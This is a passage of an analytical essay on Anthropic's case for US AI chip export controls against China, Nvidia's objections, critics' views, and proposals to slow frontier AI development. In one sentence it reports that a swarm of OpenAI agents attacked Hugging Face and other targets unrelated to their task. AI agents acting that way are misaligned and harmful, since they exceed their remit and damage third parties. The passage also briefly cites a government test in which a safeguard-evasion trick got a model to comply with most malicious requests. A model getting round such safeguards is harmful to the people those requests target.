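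The dates have moved less than he suggests. The May paper is about what the world will look like in 2028, and Anthropic expects such AI to have arrived by then, so an arrival in 2027 would fit both the essay and the paper. Two weeks after the essay, in a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic also said such AI would arrive possibly in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

Newer evidence also counts against Ding on the pace of research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence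 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Even so, AI now seems to be helping to build better AI, a possibility to which Ding gives only one paragraph, as a reader complained in the comments.

Ding's other objections don't depend on how fast the models improve. Anthropic's paper says that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that economies and armies took far longer to adopt the more than ten general-purpose technologies he has researched. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. He also describes an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its poor output. A whole army would find this harder. METR's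 assessment doesn't address this objection, since it measures progress inside an AI company rather than adoption elsewhere.

If Ding is right about adoption, the case for the controls depends on the time period considered. The controls delay China by some months or years, but their drawbacks build up slowly as China develops its own advanced chips and supply chains shift out of reach of future controls. The delay might be decisive over two years but outweighed by these drawbacks over ten. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that there is little evidence it will challenge US and allied leadership.

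Ding also rejects the idea that China would make better use of equally good AI. He points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the US rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between industry and the military. This is good evidence against a general Chinese advantage, but weaker evidence against a narrow one, because an authoritarian government could concentrate on a few weapons while most businesses lag. Bauschard's point that drones need minerals, factories and engineers as well as models supports Amodei's argument here, since China is strong in manufacturing. It also suggests that a US lead in models alone might be less commanding than Amodei hopes.

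Finally, Ding objects to considering only two futures. He notes that American and Chinese AI are already entangled. For example, the US startup Perplexity offers subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He also thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian repression will spread around the world if China keeps pace in AI. Many people once wrongly expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks Anthropic is making the opposite mistake.

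### Should the US seek dominance at all?

Some critics reject the goal, whether or not chip controls would achieve it. In 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, the writer would grudgingly choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but denies that these are the only options. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum idea that whoever first reaches human-level AI wins.

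Amodei defends the controls partly on safety grounds. When ChinaTalk asked how he could support them after years of warning about racing, he said that the two positions were not really opposed, and that he worried about a race between equals. Anthropic's paper argues that companies with a rival just behind them will skip precautions, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick to get round safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. These figures show weak protection against misuse, but they are little evidence of which country's companies are more likely to lose control of an AI system. Ding doubts that a large US lead makes AI safer, and cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong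 and colleagues in which extra competitors increase the danger under some conditions and reduce it under others.

A US lead could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought US companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about Chinese leaders, but it follows from Amodei's premises. The stronger and more lasting a US lead would be, the more reason China has to act before the US gains it. Amodei doesn't address this risk in the 2025 essay.

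### From winning the race to slowing it

In January 2026 Amodei still held that slowing AI was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). He publicly changed his mind on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task.

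Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. In a passage that Shultz quotes, he says any slowdown in the second step must be "limited by the lead" that US companies have, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, Amodei would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on distillation and improve security at AI companies.

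Export controls thus have a purpose they lacked in 2025. Besides keeping China behind, they now determine how long US companies can slow down without losing their lead. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" to work on safety. Under his own rule, a lead of a few months allows a slowdown of only a few months, so to get that time he needs either a much longer lead or an agreement with Beijing.

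Leavy (2026) called the proposal "a gift to China" in a headline for UnHerd, while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, in criticism carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), called the proposed curbs "hostile" and "groundless". Parrack thinks the US has room to slow down because it would keep its main advantage, computing power. If China put half of its computing power into research, the US could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much as China left for running AI. A US slowdown might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

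In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still argues that the US should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and that a complete pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But an agreement with Beijing may be harder to combine with the controls. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

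## How did Anthropic press for export controls, and why did Nvidia object?

Amodei asked for tighter controls before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. On 6 January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger addressed the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. They predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027, and wanted the US to develop it actively at home while keeping strong export controls. Anthropic (2025) made similar recommendations to the White House science office in March. Semafor noted that Anthropic's support for stronger chip controls put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia.

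### The Diffusion Rule

Anthropic next addressed the Biden administration's three-tier system for chip exports, formally called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule limited how many chips countries could import and also governed where companies could install them and how they had to secure them.

The 18 allies in the top tier could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy practically none. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Each of these countries could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, with more for operators that met strict security terms. A single buyer in one of them could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

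Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a post of 30 April, backed the rule and asked for three changes. The first was a lower licence-free limit for the middle tier, because a smuggler can split a large order into small ones. Thirty shell companies buying 1,700 chips each would together get 51,000, about as many as DeepSeek reportedly had. Anthropic also wanted the government to adjust the tiers according to how well each country secured its data centres and how much smuggling went through it, and to spend more on enforcement.

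Companies that sell computing power abroad objected to the rule. Oracle (2025) had called it "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" in February. It also cited DeepSeek as a reason to doubt that the US lead in chips was large enough to hold China back, an inference that Amodei's essay disputed.

### Baby bumps and lobsters

Anthropic's post mentioned smuggling operations worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as well as processors hidden in "prosthetic baby bumps" and chips packed with live lobsters. On 1 May Nvidia replied that American companies should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about people smuggling large, heavy and delicate electronics this way.

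Both incidents happened. In 2022 Chinese customs officers caught a woman with about 200 processors under a fake pregnancy belly, and in 2023 smugglers hid 70 graphics cards in a shipment of lobsters. But the woman was carrying ordinary computer processors, which the AI chip rules didn't cover. At 70 cards a time, moving the million chips that Amodei worries about would take more than 14,000 trips. The two cases show that people smuggle electronics into China, which nobody disputed, but they are little evidence about bulk smuggling of AI chips, which relies more on shell companies and false paperwork. Nvidia's response had a similar weakness, because the company mocked the silly examples and ignored the large operations.

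Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). In March 2026, after prosecutors brought the Supermicro smuggling case, two senators asked the Commerce Department whether such remarks had misled the officials who grant export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

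The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked that its replacement keep most of the computing power for training frontier models in the US and require strong security at data centres abroad.

### From the H20 to the H200

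Amodei's essay asked the US government to restrict the H20, and the government did so in April 2025. In July it began to license sales again. A month later it announced that Nvidia and AMD would give it 15% of the proceeds, though Fortune (2025) reported in late August that no regulation to that effect had appeared. Chinese companies then bought very few H20s. Sales came to about $50 million in a quarter, which Nvidia's finance chief blamed on geopolitical tension and growing competition, according to TrendForce.

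When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it but called strict export controls a crucial next step. In September it changed its terms to bar any company more than half owned by Chinese firms from using its models, wherever the company was based. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

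On 2 December Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden administration official who works on national security policy at Anthropic, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Chhabra (2025) said Chinese laboratories were using distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute". He described one competition to build the best models and another to spread them around the world. The second is close to Huang's main concern. Both men want other countries to use American AI technology, but they disagree about whether to sell it to China.

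The next day Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators, Fortune (2025) reported. Within a week Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, and China can't make anything comparable at scale. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the plan was to bring the chips from Taiwan through the US and charge an import tariff on the way, according to Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* (2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case.

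At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison makes some sense if, as he believes, enough chips will soon give a country a decisive military advantage. But a nuclear weapon is dangerous as soon as it arrives, whereas China would need a great many H200s, and good models to run on them, to gain that advantage. China also has its own chip industry, and Nvidia's argument is about how the controls affect that industry.

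### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has moved towards Amodei's position. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. In July 2026 the act's Republican sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, got another measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the 2027 bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. Beijing protested that this and two related measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

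Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a description of this as "a significant endorsement". Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary, and gives the main terms:

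| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months; target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
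| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules |

As of 4 December the bill was not yet law. The government already wasn't allowing sales to China of Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200, so the ban would mainly stop a president from changing that policy. H200 licences would remain possible unless Congress objected. The provision on remote use could matter more, since it addresses the legal route through Southeast Asian data centres that the 2025 essay missed.

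Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under its licences. It still made $2.4 billion there in the last quarter from less advanced chips. At the hearing, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his legislation and now claimed to support it.

### Nvidia's case

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate, Huang (2026) said America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. But he also wants the world's AI infrastructure to use American technology, and at the hearing he argued that US companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad with the government's permission.

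He argues that if American companies can't compete for China's AI chip market, which he valued at $50 billion in May 2025, Huawei would get Nvidia's customers there without having to make a better product. Their money would pay for research and larger factories, and Chinese programmers would learn to write for Huawei's chips. Huawei could then sell both the chips and the software to other countries. The US would lose revenue and eventually leverage, because threatening to withhold chips is useless once China can do without them.

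Huang compared this to 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier, in remarks quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He has also said that selling China deliberately weakened chips drives buyers away without slowing Beijing, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the same idea more bluntly, saying the US should have been getting its rivals "hooked" on American infrastructure.

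The argument is strongest on software. Most AI developers have spent years working with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Few would do that by choice, but export controls give Chinese developers a reason to. Once they have switched, they may not return to Nvidia, even if the US lifts the controls.

### Would selling chips hold Huawei back?

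Part of Anthropic's reply is an estimate, cited in its May 2026 paper, that Huawei will make only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is roughly right, Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity, not buyers, so an H200 sold to China would add to the country's supply without taking a sale from Huawei. Controls on chipmaking machines also address Huang's objection better than controls on chips do, because a protected market is worth less to a company that can't expand production.

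Other figures also suggest that Huawei's output is small but growing. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's top export controls official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is four times DeepSeek's reported stock but a fifth of the million that Amodei had in mind. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Neither figure is ideal, because Kessler's department enforces the controls and Huawei's plans could slip.

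The percentages also don't show whether Huawei's output is growing. If they fall from 4% to 2% in 2027, Huawei's output stays the same if Nvidia's doubles, and doubles if Nvidia's quadruples. Huawei could therefore be building up the scale that Huang warns about while falling further behind Nvidia. The estimate also leaves out China's other chipmakers. It is good evidence that China will be short of chips in 2026 and 2027, the years in Amodei's forecast, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

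Recent sales weaken Huang's case against the controls. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese companies bought few. H200 shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and the company told investors that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the chips its licences covered. Beijing was therefore protecting Huawei's market even when the US government was willing to allow sales. Huang can answer that Beijing learned from the earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers. That may be true, but it is a much stronger argument against having imposed the controls than for lifting them now.

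### Two interested parties

Both companies would gain from the policies they recommend. Nvidia wants to sell chips, while Anthropic competes with Chinese models. When chips are scarce, fewer sales to China also leave more for American buyers such as Anthropic. McKay, in *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*, also notes Anthropic's approval of the Diffusion Rule for helping to ensure that American firms build new data centres in the United States.

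Anthropic and Nvidia also share financial interests. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia chips. Anthropic said its February 2026 funding round included part of Nvidia's investment. So at Davos Amodei was attacking a sale by one of Anthropic's suppliers and investors.

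Critics on each side make a lot of motives. RealClearPolicy's piece dwells on Anthropic's former Biden officials. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in the hearing transcript published by Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, accused Huang of risking national security for profit. A motive is a good reason to discount someone's word, but it doesn't make the claim false. Probability theory gives the reason:

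odds after the statement = odds before × P(says it if true) / P(says it if false)

If Huang would say that controls help Huawei whether or not they do, the fraction equals 1 and his statement doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true. The same reasoning applies to Amodei's warnings about China.

Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests. Huang had a commercial reason to deny that smugglers were getting his chips into China, so his admission counts for more than his earlier denials, although by then the evidence was hard to deny. Anthropic gave up revenue when it cut off Chinese-owned customers, which suggests that Amodei believes what he says about China, though he could still be wrong. People with neither chips nor models to sell have also backed the controls. David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, a think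 tank, defended them in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026).
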